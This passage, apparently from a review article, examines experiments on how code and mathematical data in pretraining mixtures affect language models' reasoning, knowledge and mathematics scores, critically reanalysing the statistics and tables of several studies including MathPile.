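General knowledge is the most informative of the four. In the fixed-budget sweep by Aryabumi and colleagues, code replaced text, so the models could have lost knowledge simply because they saw less text. The additive design removes no text and trains the models for longer, yet the score falls at least as fast, by about 5 points on the fitted line from no code to half code. The reduction in text therefore cannot fully explain the loss.

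Petty and colleagues suggest that a model needs training data made up mostly of language to develop the right expectations about language, and that adding code reduces language's share even when the amount of text stays the same. Limited capacity could have the same effect, because a model with 374 million parameters can store only so much and code takes up some of the space. Greater capacity would ease the second problem but not the first, so the two explanations lead to different predictions for large models.

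### Does code help on average?

Someone could pick individual tasks to support either side, so Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025) also tested the slopes of all their BIG-Bench tasks together. The test is meant to separate real effects of code from the rises and falls in score that will occur by chance among so many tasks.

They calculated the slope of the score against code share for each task, then shuffled the code shares within each task and recalculated the slopes. Shuffling destroys any real connection between code and performance, so the second set shows what slopes look like when code has no effect. They compared the two sets on several measures, such as the mean and the variance.

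To judge whether a difference was larger than chance would produce, they pooled the real and shuffled slopes, split the pool at random into two groups, and measured the difference between the groups. They did this 10,000 times. The p-value is the fraction of random splits with a difference at least as large as the real one, and they treated values below 0.05 as significant. For multiple-choice tasks in the fixed-budget design, the results were:

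| Measure | What a difference would mean | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Code changes the average task | 0.10 |
| Variance | Code spreads the tasks further apart | 0.0002 |
| Upper quartile | The tasks that gain most gain more than chance allows | 0.006 |
| Lower quartile | The tasks that lose most lose more than chance allows | 0.74 |

Code clearly affected performance, since the slopes were much more spread out than slopes from shuffled data. The tasks that responded best to code also improved by more than chance would explain. The mean did not shift significantly, moving by less than two points from no code to all code.

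In their discussion, however, Petty and colleagues write that code tends to produce a statistically significant improvement in aggregate BIG-Bench performance, and that adding it is "on balance helpful". They chose the mean to show whether code helps on average, but in this condition the mean does not support that summary. They report broadly similar results in the other conditions. The quartiles offer some support for a weaker claim, because the top of the distribution moved and the bottom did not. Code produced reliable gains on some tasks, and the test found no matching group of reliable losses.

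They recommend that chatbots train on more code than two widely used public corpora contain, but note that they gave every task equal weight and did not study how later stages such as instruction tuning interact with the share of code. The weighting matters a great deal because BIG-Bench contains several arithmetic tasks, and arithmetic is where code helped. Someone who uses a chatbot to look up facts or rewrite sentences depends on abilities that declined in the same experiments.

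### Nine mixtures at two sizes

In *The Magic Correlations*, a more recent study from Google, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) varied the share of code as part of a project on whether scores after pretraining predict scores after supervised fine-tuning. They trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures and tested them on 20 benchmarks, none in mathematics or programming.

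Fan and colleagues report correlations between the share of code and the score on each test. A correlation of −1 means that scores fall in a perfect straight line as the share of code increases, +1 means that they rise in one, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship. For the models with 1 billion parameters, the correlation was −0.94 for HellaSwag and −0.77 for PIQA, but +0.51 for SIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations. (The caption of their chart instead gives −0.80 for HellaSwag at this size and −0.94 for the smaller models, but both values are strongly negative.) The researchers suggest that code contains little information about physical objects and events but may help with more abstract reasoning.

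The design of the mixtures makes this hard to confirm. Fan and colleagues combined three sources of web text with three sets of proportions:

| Code | Web pages | Curated text (encyclopedia articles, papers, books, forum answers) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 65% | 10% |
| 35% | 45% | 20% |
| 45% | 25% | 30% |

For each percentage point of code added, the share of web text falls by two points and the share of curated text rises by one. Because the shares change in fixed proportion, a correlation of −0.94 with code is also a correlation of +0.94 with web text. HellaSwag tests whether a model can tell how ordinary scenes continue, and web pages describe many such scenes, so cutting web text from 65% to 25% could lower the score even if code were harmless. Similarly, the gain on SIQA could come from tripling the curated text.

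Each correlation is also based on only nine mixtures per model size, with three levels of code. With nine data points, chance alone would produce a correlation stronger than about 0.67 in either direction one time in twenty. The correlations for HellaSwag and PIQA pass that threshold, but the positive ones for SIQA (0.51), BoolQ (0.35) and CommonsenseQA (0.24) do not, so only the physical side of the contrast between physical and social reasoning has statistical support. A correlation also doesn't measure the size of a change. HellaSwag scores could fall by one point or by ten and still give −0.94.

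The lowest share of code in the nine mixtures is 25%, which is where Aryabumi and colleagues found their peak. Fan and colleagues' results can therefore show what happens as the share rises above that level, but not whether some code is better than none.

Within that range, they also test the models after instruction tuning, which the other two studies do not. The nine mixtures ranked almost the same on HellaSwag before and after supervised fine-tuning, with a correlation of 0.99 at both model sizes. On PIQA, the correlation was 0.71 at the larger size. Fine-tuning on general instructions did not undo the differences that the pretraining mixture had created on these two tests. On MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, the ranking after pretraining did not reliably predict the ranking after fine-tuning, with a correlation of −0.34 for the smaller models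 and 0.53 for the larger ones.

### Where the studies meet

The individual scores in *The Magic Correlations* suggest a possible explanation for the flat part of Aryabumi and colleagues' reasoning curve. Their average includes HellaSwag, PIQA, SIQA and BoolQ. If the first two fall as code increases while the others hold steady or rise, the average can stay level up to 75% code even though the model is changing a good deal. Petty and colleagues found a similar pattern across BIG-Bench, where the mean hardly moved and the variance grew. All three studies therefore give reason to distrust a single score for general reasoning.

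The losses are also more consistent than the gains. Factual knowledge declined with more code in both studies that tested it directly, and in one of them it declined even when the amount of text was held constant. Performance on tasks that depend on ordinary English or everyday physical events got worse in the experiments that reported them separately. The best-supported gains outside programming are in arithmetic and in translating sentences into formulas, both of which are close to programming. For tasks less like programming, the main evidence of a gain is the four-point advantage that Aryabumi and colleagues measured before the cooldown, but the cooldown removed most of it.

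### What small models cannot show

The largest model in any of these experiments has 2.8 billion parameters, and most have fewer than 500 million. Their small size limits the conclusions in several ways, including which abilities the researchers could test. Fu and colleagues had credited training on code with models' ability to do chain-of-thought reasoning, but none of these three studies tests it. The models in these studies mostly choose among options or give a short answer, because models this small rarely benefit from writing out steps. Petty and colleagues note that they could not study instruction following or more advanced forms of learning from examples in the prompt. Code could do little for HellaSwag scores and still have a large effect on long, multi-step solutions.

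The trade-off between reasoning and knowledge may also change with model size. When Aryabumi and colleagues increased model size from 470 million to 2.8 billion parameters without adding training tokens, knowledge scores nearly tripled, while reasoning improved by only 5 to 9%. The smaller models evidently lacked capacity for facts. A large model might train on the same share of code and lose much less knowledge. In that case the best share would be higher than 25%, but these experiments can't be used to estimate how much higher.

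Some effects reverse as models get larger. In experiments by Fan and colleagues, the correlation between code and MNLI scores was 0.12 at 240 million parameters and −0.68 at 1 billion. The effect of changing the web text also reversed. Compared with lightly filtered pages, pages selected for educational value raised the average score on tests of whether one sentence follows from another by 5.0 points in the smaller models and lowered it by 4.4 in the larger ones. Fan and colleagues advise testing a mixture at several sizes before a full training run. These reversals also weaken the argument that a pattern seen at both 470 million and 2.8 billion parameters should hold at all larger sizes.

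Training budgets differ as much as model sizes. These models were trained on at most 440 billion tokens, and Aryabumi and colleagues had 503 billion tokens of text available, so their code replaced fresh text. A developer training on many trillions of tokens may run short of good text and have to choose between adding code and repeating text already used. Code could compare more favorably in that situation, but none of the three studies tested it.

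## Removal experiments that separate pure code, explained code and mathematics

Most of the experiments so far treat code as a single category, so they cannot show whether a gain comes from the programs or from the explanations around them. To separate the two, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed only the standalone programs from the training data and compared the resulting model with one trained on everything. In a second comparison, they removed mathematics.

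The paper concludes that pure code makes models much better at programming, does not improve reasoning in general, and lowers scores on difficult mathematics. The effect on programming is beyond doubt. The effect on mathematics is harder to interpret, because the models trained without code were given more mathematics instead, and because some raw scores in the appendix contradict the main text.

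### Seven kinds of data and two removals

The corpus contains about 10 trillion tokens in seven domains: web pages, pure code, code-text data, mathematics, Wikipedia, books and multilingual text. Pure code came mainly from GitHub. Zhao and colleagues stripped out comments and boilerplate, then kept only files that were more than 60% code and passed a syntax check. Code-text data came mostly from web pages where code snippets alternate with explanation. The mathematics came from research papers, teaching sites and synthetic material the team generated.

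The main models are mixture-of-experts models. Each layer contains a set of small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token, so the model uses only some of its parameters at a time. The main version has 64 experts. Zhao and colleagues also trained versions with 32 and 16 experts, and two dense models, with 5 billion and 1 billion parameters, which use all their parameters for every token.

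The removal experiments compared three mixtures: the full corpus, the corpus without pure code, and the corpus without mathematics. When a domain was removed, the others grew in proportion to keep the total number of training tokens the same. All three mixtures included code-text data.

The corpus contains 10 trillion tokens, but the models probably trained on only a small part of it. The published settings, which are for the version with 16 experts, list 24,000 training steps of 2,048 sequences each. With sequences of 4,096 tokens, a common length, that makes about 200 billion tokens. Reaching 10 trillion would take sequences of roughly 200,000 tokens. The learning rate also stayed constant after a short warm-up, so a model trained this way had no cooldown. In the experiments by Aryabumi and colleagues, the cooldown stage removed most of the differences between recipes.

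### What pure code changed

Zhao and colleagues report that including pure code lowered the main model's mathematics scores by 14.38% on average, and by 71.53% on Minerva-Math, a set of difficult problems. These figures must be relative changes, because the model cannot have lost 71.53 points on a test where none of the published scores is above 18.01%.

The paper gives raw scores for the four other versions, in an appendix, but not for the main model. In the table below, each pair shows the percentage correct with pure code, then without it.

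| Test | Main model, relative change | 32 experts | 16 experts | Dense, 5B | Dense, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +0.4% | 54.6 / 56.5 | 46.4 / 49.7 | 64.6 / 63.1 | 27.0 / 29.6 |
| MATH | −22.64% | 26.4 / 33.6 | 24.0 / 27.0 | 38.0 / 45.4 | 22.8 / 25.6 |
| Minerva-Math | −71.53% | 9.9 / 13.6 | 9.9 / 13.2 | 18.0 / 14.3 | 7.4 / 7.0 |
| OlympiadBench | −47.16% | 10.2 / 9.3 | 14.2 / 10.8 | 15.6 / 12.9 | 4.2 / 0.6 |
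| Mathematics average | −14.38% | 36.2 / 38.5 | 31.6 / 32.9 | 45.1 / 46.6 | 20.1 / 25.1 |

Pure code lowered the MATH score and the mathematics average in all five comparisons. Zhao and colleagues do not report repeating any run from a different random starting point, so this agreement is the best available check on chance, and it makes luck an unlikely explanation for the direction of the effect. The size is another matter. In three of the four versions with raw scores, the average fell by between 1.3 and 2.3 points, or 3 to 6%, far less than the 14.38% reported for the main model. The dense 1B model has a published gap of 5 points, but a simple average of the seven scores listed for it gives a gap of only 1.2. (The published average may include tests that the appendix leaves out.)

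All four versions with raw scores did better with code on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. The test appears to have 675 questions, so the gains range from 6 questions to 24. Yet the 47.16% loss on OlympiadBench is one of the main supports for the claim that code does the most harm on the hardest problems. Minerva-Math scores fell with code in two versions and rose in the other two. Zhao and colleagues write that the appendix results are consistent with the main text. That is true of MATH and of the average, but the evidence that the harm grows with difficulty is weak.

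The appendix also contains at least one error. Four of the five rows of category averages are identical for the 16-expert and 32-expert models, although many of their individual scores differ.

The gains in programming are much larger. With pure code, the dense 5B model solved 48.8% of HumanEval, compared with 25.0% without it. The 1B model solved 24.4% with pure code and 2.4% without it. The larger model's 25.0% shows how much programming a model can learn from explained code and the snippets that remain in other text.

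Outside mathematics and programming, pure code mostly lowered scores slightly. The main model scored 2.11% lower on PIQA and 2.39% lower on HellaSwag. The dense 5B model averaged 46.6% with code and 48.5% without across MMLU, a similar Chinese test and the science sections of both. The 1B model averaged 31.1% with code and 35.7% without. The larger model lost less, as one would expect if code competes with facts for limited capacity, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

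### What mathematics changed

As expected, removing mathematics from the training data lowered the 32-expert model's mathematics scores, from 54.6% to 25.2% on GSM8K and from 26.4% to 7.0% on MATH. The effects on other abilities are less clear.

| Test | Main model, relative change | 32 experts | 16 experts | Dense, 5B | Dense, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces | +37.11% | 5.6 / 3.9 | 1.2 / 1.2 | 1.2 / 5.9 | 1.2 / 1.2 |
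| LiveCodeBench | +11.26% | 4.9 / 5.6 | 6.1 / 5.4 | 8.5 / 9.3 | 0.7 / 1.3 |
| CruxEval | −17.30% | 24.8 / 21.1 | 19.1 / 14.2 | 35.9 / 34.9 | 13.4 / 11.9 |
| HellaSwag | −2.94% | unclear | 56.2 / 57.6 | 61.6 / 63.0 | 47.4 / 49.0 |

(The 32-expert model's HellaSwag and PIQA scores look swapped or misprinted.)

Codeforces and LiveCodeBench both use problems from programming contests, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that mathematical text teaches algorithmic and symbolic skills that help with them. The other versions do not support this. On LiveCodeBench, three of the four did better without mathematics. On Codeforces, eight of the twelve runs in the appendix have the same score, 1.17, which is probably the lowest possible. Most of these models are too weak for contest problems, and when scores are this low, a few solved problems can produce a relative gain of 37%.

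CruxEval tests whether a model can predict a short program's output, or find an input that would produce a given output. Zhao and colleagues report that mathematical data lowered the main model's score by 17.30%, and conclude that such data competes with reasoning that mixes several skills. In the other four versions, however, it raised the score. The main model may behave differently because it has more experts, or one of the published figures may be wrong. Determining which would require the main model's raw scores.

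The drop on HellaSwag is small but consistent. Mathematics lowered the score by 1.4 to 1.6 points in the three versions with usable scores, and pure code lowered it by about the same amount, 1.2 to 1.7 points. Both results fit the pattern that Fan and colleagues found for code, in which scores on tests about ordinary scenes fall when technical data replaces web text.

### More mathematics in place of code

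When the total amount of training data is fixed, removing pure code also raises the share of mathematics. Zhao and colleagues do not give the shares in their corpus, but if pure code made up 10 to 30% of it, the code-free models trained on 11 to 43% more mathematics than the comparison models. The MATH score collapsed when mathematics was removed, so the amount of mathematics clearly matters for these tests, and the extra mathematics could account for some or all of the gain.

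Zhao and colleagues partly accept this. They describe their results as the effect of substituting one kind of data for another under a fixed budget, and in an appendix they attribute the lower mathematics scores to the extra code leaving less room for mathematical data. Elsewhere they go further and compare the effect to interference, in which learning one task disrupts another. Their experiment cannot distinguish interference from a shortage of mathematical data.

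The share of code-text data (explained code) also rises. Zhao and colleagues credit this data with much of the reasoning benefit that others attribute to code. If they are right, the code-free model should reason better because it trained on more of this data, even if pure code did no harm.

GSM8K provides a partial check on whether extra mathematics explains the gain on MATH after code was removed. In the 32-expert model, removing mathematics more than halved the GSM8K score, so the test is sensitive to mathematical data. Yet removing code, which increased the share of mathematics, raised GSM8K by only 1.9 points, compared with 7.2 for MATH. If extra mathematics fully explained the MATH gain, a clearer gain on GSM8K might be expected. But easy word problems may stop benefiting from more mathematics sooner than competition problems do, so the small GSM8K gain does not rule out that explanation.

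A better test would replace pure code with web text alone and hold mathematics and code-text data constant, or would use the additive design and language-only controls of Petty and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues report neither test. Their comparison is still useful to a developer allocating a fixed training budget, since it indicates that a model meant mainly for mathematics would do better with less pure code and more of the other types of data.

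### Mathematics that looks like code

In a third experiment, Zhao and colleagues looked for mathematical texts, which they call cognitive scaffolds, that might improve reasoning without hurting programming. The idea is that a model learns more from a solution that shows its subgoals, intermediate results and checks than from one that jumps to the answer.

The paper illustrates the format with the problem of finding every integer n for which n² + n + 1 divides n⁵ + n² + 1. The solution starts by setting d = n² + n + 1. Because n³ − 1 = (n − 1)d, the numbers n³ and 1 leave the same remainder when divided by d, so n⁵ can be replaced by n². This reduces the expression to 2n² + 1, and subtracting 2d leaves −2n − 1. So d must divide 2n + 1, which is possible only for a few small integers that the solver can check one by one. Each step has a heading, and the formulas sit on indented lines.

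Reading trillions of tokens to find such solutions would be impractical, so Zhao and colleagues trained FastText, a simple and very fast text classifier, to tell 200,000 samples of code from 200,000 samples of web text. They then ran it on their mathematics corpus and kept the texts it scored as most like code. They used code only as an example of well-organized text, and they report finding no leftover programs in a spot check of the selection.

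The selected texts then replaced part of the ordinary mathematics, with the total share of mathematics unchanged. This makes the experiment cleaner than the removals, because the balance between mathematics and the other domains stays the same. The relative changes were:

| Test | Change with scaffolds |
|---|---|
| OlympiadBench | +47.78% |
| College Math | +30.05% |
| MATH | +23.17% |
| MathBench | +14.51% |
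| CMath (Chinese school problems) | −2.00% |
| GSM8K | −6.29% |
| Mathematics average | +17.56% |
| Programming | about −1% |

Performance improved on hard problems and fell slightly on easy ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a formal, step-by-step style hinders a model on problems it could solve directly in ordinary language. They did not test different amounts of replacement, and they do not claim that more scaffolds would always be better.

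It is less certain that visible reasoning caused the gains. The classifier was 96.96% accurate on a validation set, and 99.98% of the samples it labelled as structured really were. But these figures measure how well it separates code from web text, not how well it recognizes good reasoning in mathematics.

The team's own description of the selected texts adds to the doubt:

| Average per text | Original mathematics corpus | Selected texts |
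|---|---|---|
| Symbol density | 0.036 | 0.052 |
| Derivation steps | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Indentation ratio | 0.0006 | 0.54 |
| Length | 531 | 2,821 |

The selected texts differ most from the rest in layout and length. They are over five times as long but contain only about one more step, so their steps are roughly four times further apart. A classifier trained on code has evidently learned to detect indentation, which is common in programs and almost absent from the rest of the mathematics.

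Indentation could be a marker for something else. The mathematics corpus includes synthetic solutions, which language models tend to lay out neatly, and the classifier may have selected many of these. Longer texts may also contain fuller explanations. A comparison with random texts of equal length, or with synthetic texts that the classifier rejected, would help identify the cause. The method seems to raise mathematics scores whatever the reason, but the results are incomplete evidence that structured reasoning is what transfers. All the reported gains are in mathematics. Zhao and colleagues suggest that program verification, experimental design and causal modeling might also benefit, but they report no tests in these areas.

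### Which experts handle which tokens

Zhao and colleagues also looked for signs of competition between kinds of data inside their mixture-of-experts models. They recorded how often the router activated each expert while the models answered questions in mathematics, programming and general knowledge, then compared the models trained on reduced mixtures with the model trained on the full corpus.

Their measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. If P(i) and Q(i) are the probabilities that two models choose expert i, and M(i) is the average of the two, then

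JS = ½ Σ P(i) log(P(i) / M(i)) + ½ Σ Q(i) log(Q(i) / M(i))

Removing pure code greatly changed the routing of programming questions. Removing mathematics changed the routing of mathematics questions, and removing code also did so to some extent. Zhao and colleagues read this overlap as a sign that the two kinds of data interact inside the model. Removing the scaffolds caused smaller changes spread over many experts, which they interpret as evidence that scaffolds improve reasoning without disrupting how the experts divide the work.

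This is weak support because nothing fixes in advance which expert will specialize in what. Suppose two models each have two experts, one of which handles 90% of the tokens in programming questions. If that is expert 1 in the first model and expert 2 in the second, the models work identically, but the formula gives a divergence of 0.37 (with natural logarithms), more than half of the maximum of 0.69. Zhao and colleagues make such differences more likely by adding random noise to the router's choices early in training. They do not report the divergence between two models trained on the same mixture, which would show how much of the change is accidental.

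Swapping some mathematical texts for others changes the training data much less than removing a whole domain, so it should alter the routing less, whatever the scaffolds do. This is a simpler explanation for the scaffolds' small effect. The analysis also does not test whether a change in routing affects the answers, which would require changing the router's choices in a trained model and measuring the result.

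### Markup and the conflict with earlier work

Aryabumi and colleagues found that a model's reasoning scores were highest when code made up 25% of the training data, while Zhao and colleagues found no general benefit from code. Zhao and colleagues attribute the conflict mainly to how the two studies defined code. Aryabumi and colleagues counted Markdown, HTML and similar markup as code, and these files contain a lot of ordinary writing that could have improved the scores.

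The earlier study provides some evidence for this. Reasoning improved when markup replaced part of the GitHub code, and also when discussion threads and notebooks replaced part of it. Both substitutions add the kind of mixed material that Zhao and colleagues exclude from pure code.

The largest gain came from synthetic Python problems, but this may not be evidence for pure code. In VentureBeat's *Code in pre-training data improves LLMs performance at non-coding tasks*, Aryabumi explains that the team generated the solutions from written problem statements. If the training text included those statements, Zhao and colleagues would probably classify the whole set as code-text data.

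Markup cannot be the full explanation, however, because the two studies measured different things. Zhao and colleagues found their largest losses in mathematics, which the earlier study's reasoning average does not include. The studies share only three tests, PIQA, HellaSwag and ARC-Easy (simple school science questions), and a small loss on these could disappear in the earlier study's average.

The two studies also started from different baselines. The text-only model of Aryabumi and colleagues trained without GitHub or Stack Exchange, so it had seen few worked technical explanations. The code-free models of Zhao and colleagues still trained on a whole domain of explained code. Code-like material could easily help a model that has seen little of it more than one that has already trained on some. If so, both findings would be correct. This seems a better explanation than markup alone, because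 it would apply even if both teams had defined code in the same way.

In a summary for general readers, Zhao and colleagues ask whether the benefit comes from code itself or from examples that combine code-like structure with explanations and mathematics. They did not test the second possibility, because they kept code-text data in every mixture they report and so could not measure its contribution directly. The scaffolds do not provide that measurement either, because they come from the mathematics domain. The removals support only a narrower conclusion, that adding standalone programs to a mixture that already contains explained code does little for abilities other than programming. Perturbation studies, such as *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), approach the same problem by altering code instead of removing it.

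Few developers separate code from explanation this strictly, and those who train on commented files may not see the full losses reported for pure code.

### Removing data after training

An earlier study, *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2024), found the opposite effect of code on mathematics. The team took the already trained 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and made it forget 48 datasets, one at a time, because retraining it without each one would have cost far too much.

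To do this, they reversed the usual training step, adjusting the parameters to make the correct next token less likely. Whenever the model got worse at predicting other text, they paused and trained it on that text until it recovered. They stopped when the dataset was as hard for the model to predict as a scrambled version of the same text had been at the start.

When the model forgot collections of programming problems, grouped by algorithm, its mathematical reasoning became much worse. Forgetting high-quality mathematical text had a similarly large effect. Zhao, Du and colleagues conclude that mathematics and programming depend on closely related abilities.

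But making a model forget code is different from never training it on code. A model trained on code may use the same parameters for programs and equations, so damaging them will hurt both, even though a model that never saw code might have learned to solve equations in some other way. Unlearning also affects related subjects. When the team tested the method by making the model forget Wikipedia's mathematics articles, perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, rose from 5.6 to 28.1 for mathematics, but also from 5.5 to 10.6 for physics. Unlearning also doesn't replace the forgotten data, whereas the 2026 experiments replaced code with more of everything else. Both results can be right, because a finished model may rely on what it learned from code, while a new model with a fixed budget could learn more mathematics from other data.

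Removing code from training text can improve programming accuracy. In an experiment from *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, while mid-training text, 0.5% of the mixture, helped it retain other skills. Named code sources made up 24.8% of that text. Removing them raised programming accuracy from 16.51% to 18.65% when the 0.5% share stayed constant, but made little difference when the share faded to zero by the end. The remaining text may still have contained code. Since the effect depended on the schedule, a result from one training stage does not reliably predict the result at another.

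### Leaving out one source at a time

In *MobileLLM-R1*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested which data to use for a family of small models with up to 950 million parameters. They trained models from scratch on seven sources, leaving out a different one each time. The sources were FineWeb-Edu (web pages that a classifier selected for educational value), Wikipedia, research papers, Stack Exchange, StarCoder (code from GitHub), OpenWebMath (mathematical web pages) and Algebraic Stack (code related to mathematics).

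They measured how well each model predicted three collections of sample text, one each for code, mathematics and general knowledge. The value of a source is the increase in average loss when the model trains without it:

ΔL = L(trained without the source) − L(trained on all sources)

A positive value means that the source helped. The researchers drew tokens from every source with equal probability so that large sources would not dominate, and they did not repeat any data. The Wikipedia collection has only 3.7 billion tokens, so if all seven sources contributed equally, a run could not have been much longer than 26 billion tokens.

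Leaving out FineWeb-Edu did the most damage in all three areas, including mathematics and code. Zhao, Chang and colleagues describe broad web text as a kind of glue between the specialized domains. Leaving out StarCoder did its greatest damage to code, but it also hurt mathematics more than leaving out OpenWebMath hurt code. Neither code nor mathematics contributed much to general knowledge.

The result for web text is useful evidence against the idea that reasoning comes mainly from technical data, but the method probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers drew the sample texts only from documents that scored highly on the classifier used to select FineWeb-Edu, so all three collections favor educational writing. A page about algebra also consists largely of ordinary English, and a model that has seen less good prose will predict those words less well, even if it handles the equations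 as well as before. Those words affect the loss, which counts every token, whereas a test score depends on getting the answer right.

The finding that StarCoder helped mathematics may not contradict the 2026 result for pure code. The mathematics samples included documents from Algebraic Stack, which contains code, so a model that predicted code better would have a lower loss on those documents even if it were no better at solving problems. StarCoder also mixed programs with the comments and explanations around them.

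In the final recipe, FineWeb-Edu supplied 64% of the tokens in the first phase of pretraining and 55% in the second. StarCoder's share fell from 10.7% to 0.5%, while OpenWebMath's rose from 6.9% to 23.3%. The researchers set these proportions with a further calculation that estimates how much individual examples help in each of the three areas.

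## Further training on mathematical corpora: MathPile and its successors

Full pretraining is expensive, so many researchers instead train an existing model further on a mathematical corpus and compare its scores before and after. This design can show that a corpus teaches mathematics to a model that already handles language well. It can show the value of mixing only if the experiment also varies the amount of ordinary text, which most of these experiments do not do.

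### What MathPile contains

MathPile is among the best-known open corpora for further training on mathematics. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) built it by reducing 2.2 terabytes of raw material to about 9.5 billion tokens. Research papers from arXiv make up 88% of the tokens. The rest are web pages (6.5%), questions and answers from StackExchange (2.7%), textbooks and lecture notes (2.0%), mathematical Wikipedia articles (0.6%), and definitions and proofs from the website ProofWiki (under 0.1%).

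Language models wrote most of the textbooks in MathPile. The initial collection had 874 real textbooks, handouts and sets of lecture notes, and 3,889 synthetic ones. Deduplication left 3,979 documents, so at least 78% are synthetic. The synthetic share of the tokens could be much lower if the real books are longer.

Wang and colleagues first cleaned each source separately. For example, they stripped comments, figures and references from the arXiv papers and kept only StackExchange posts with enough votes. They then filtered out non-English text, using looser settings than usual because the standard software often misclassified pages full of symbols as foreign-language text. Further rules removed menus, login prompts and pages with hardly any ordinary words. Deleting duplicates, including many old versions of Wikipedia articles, cut another 714 million tokens. Finally, they searched for leaked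 test questions and removed the exact matches.

### Training on one source at a time

Wang and colleagues trained separate copies of Mistral-7B, a general model, on different parts of MathPile, with no general text added. They also tried training on three other mathematical datasets. Among the tests, SAT-MATH contains questions from the American college entrance exam, and AQuA contains multiple-choice algebra problems. All scores are percentages of questions answered correctly.

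| Further training data | Tokens | GSM8K | MATH | SAT-MATH | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 47.38 | 10.08 | 47.27 | 27.95 |
| Textbooks | 0.56 billion | 48.97 | 12.10 | 56.36 | 33.07 |
| Wikipedia | 0.18 billion | 49.96 | 9.96 | 53.63 | 35.43 |
| StackExchange | 0.87 billion | 43.06 | 11.66 | 47.27 | 30.70 |
| Web pages | 1.83 billion | 45.56 | 9.88 | 50.45 | 31.88 |
| arXiv | 0.38 billion | 47.91 | 7.50 | 42.72 | 27.55 |
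| The first four together | 4 billion | 49.88 | 11.70 | 43.18 | 25.19 |
| OpenWebMath sample | 0.59 billion | 43.21 | 7.86 | 47.72 | 24.80 |
| AMPS | 1 billion | 0.08 | 0.82 | 3.18 | 8.27 |
| DM-Mathematics | 5 billion | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Textbooks improved every score, including those on two further mathematics tests. The nine-point gain on SAT-MATH stands out but is uncertain. The scores are consistent with a test of 220 questions, on which the model would have gone from 104 correct answers to 124. The original score has a standard error of √(0.47 × 0.53 / 220), or about 3.4 points. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.7 points, and the gain would be just under two standard errors. Comparing models on the same questions is usually more precise, but Wang and colleagues do not report how many individual answers changed, which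 is needed to calculate that precision. They also give no error bars, and with so many comparisons in the table, chance alone could produce one or two differences of this size.

The two-point gain on MATH is better established because that test has 5,000 questions. The model trained on textbooks solved 605 of them, compared with 504 for the original, a difference of more than three standard errors. By the same measure, the drop to 375 after training on arXiv papers is too large to be explained by the choice of test questions. The team attributes the drop to the gap between the mathematics in research papers and in school competitions. But the arXiv run used 0.38 billion tokens, less than 5% of the arXiv text that makes up most of MathPile.

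Training on a combination of textbooks, Wikipedia, StackExchange and web pages raised scores on GSM8K and MATH, but the model answered nine fewer SAT-MATH questions and about seven fewer AQuA questions correctly. Losses this small could be chance. A model trained on textbooks alone answered 29 more SAT-MATH questions correctly than the model trained on the combination, and that gap is less likely to be chance. Textbooks made up only about a sixth of the combined text, so the other sources may have diluted their effect.

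### Collapse on narrow problem sets

Training on AMPS or DM-Mathematics, two large sets of mostly generated exercises, reduced the model's scores to nearly zero. Hendrycks and colleagues had used AMPS to make a model competitive with one 130 times larger, so the exercises can be useful. Something about training on them alone must cause the damage.

Random guessing would score about 25% on the four-option SAT-MATH questions, so scores of 3% and 0% suggest that the models had mostly stopped giving answers in a form the grading program could recognize. Wang and colleagues blame the narrow, monotonous structure of the exercises and note that such sets usually work better alongside broader text. Developers do use them that way; *K2-V2* (2025), a report on a general-purpose model, lists both DM-Mathematics and MathPile among its pretraining sources.

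### The cost of broken formulas

Wang and colleagues tested their data cleaning on Wikipedia. Training on 2.18 billion tokens of raw Wikipedia text lowered Mistral's MATH score from 10.08% to 4.48% and its SAT-MATH score from 47.27% to 13.64%. Training on a smaller sample of the same raw text did less harm.

Training on cleaned articles gave 8.58% on MATH when the formulas displayed wrongly and 9.96% when they were correct. The difference on SAT-MATH was larger, 46.81% against 53.63%. The gains from the version with correct formulas therefore come partly from better text extraction, the conversion of web pages to plain text. Later teams put much of their effort into this step.

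### Effects on general tests

An appendix gives results on general tests for three of the trained models. ARC and SciQ consist of science questions.

| Test | No further training | Textbooks | Wikipedia | StackExchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 81.93 | 80.14 | 80.57 | 80.41 |
| ARC-Challenge | 53.75 | 52.73 | 56.48 | 49.66 |
| ARC-Easy | 79.58 | 79.92 | 79.71 | 75.38 |
| SciQ | 94.0 | 95.6 | 94.8 | 90.5 |
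| HellaSwag | 81.05 | 81.15 | 82.07 | 82.87 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that general ability did not degrade significantly. This is fair for training on textbooks and Wikipedia, but training on StackExchange lowered the model's scores by 3.5 to 4.2 points on all three sets of science questions. PIQA scores fell slightly in every run, as they did in several of the pretraining experiments with more code. HellaSwag scores rose, whereas they tended to fall when technical data replaced web text during pretraining. One possible reason is that Mistral had already finished its general pretraining, so the mathematical data did not replace any web text.

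None of these runs tests whether mixing mathematics into general training data improves reasoning. Wang and colleagues report no model trained on all of MathPile or on MathPile combined with general text. They left both experiments for later because they lacked the computing power.

In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues at DeepSeek (2024) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the whole of MathPile for 150 billion tokens, or about 17 passes. Its GSM8K score went from 2.9% to 2.7% and its MATH score from 3.0% to 3.3%. The same amount of training on OpenWebMath, a corpus of mathematical web pages, raised the scores to 11.5% and 8.9%. In a 7-billion-parameter model that had already trained on code, training on 40 billion tokens of MathPile lowered GSM8K from 29.0% to 23.6%. MathPile on its own is evidently a poor way to teach a model to solve problems. It could still be useful as a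 small part of a larger mixture, but these runs used no other text.

### Minerva, Llemma and DeepSeekMath

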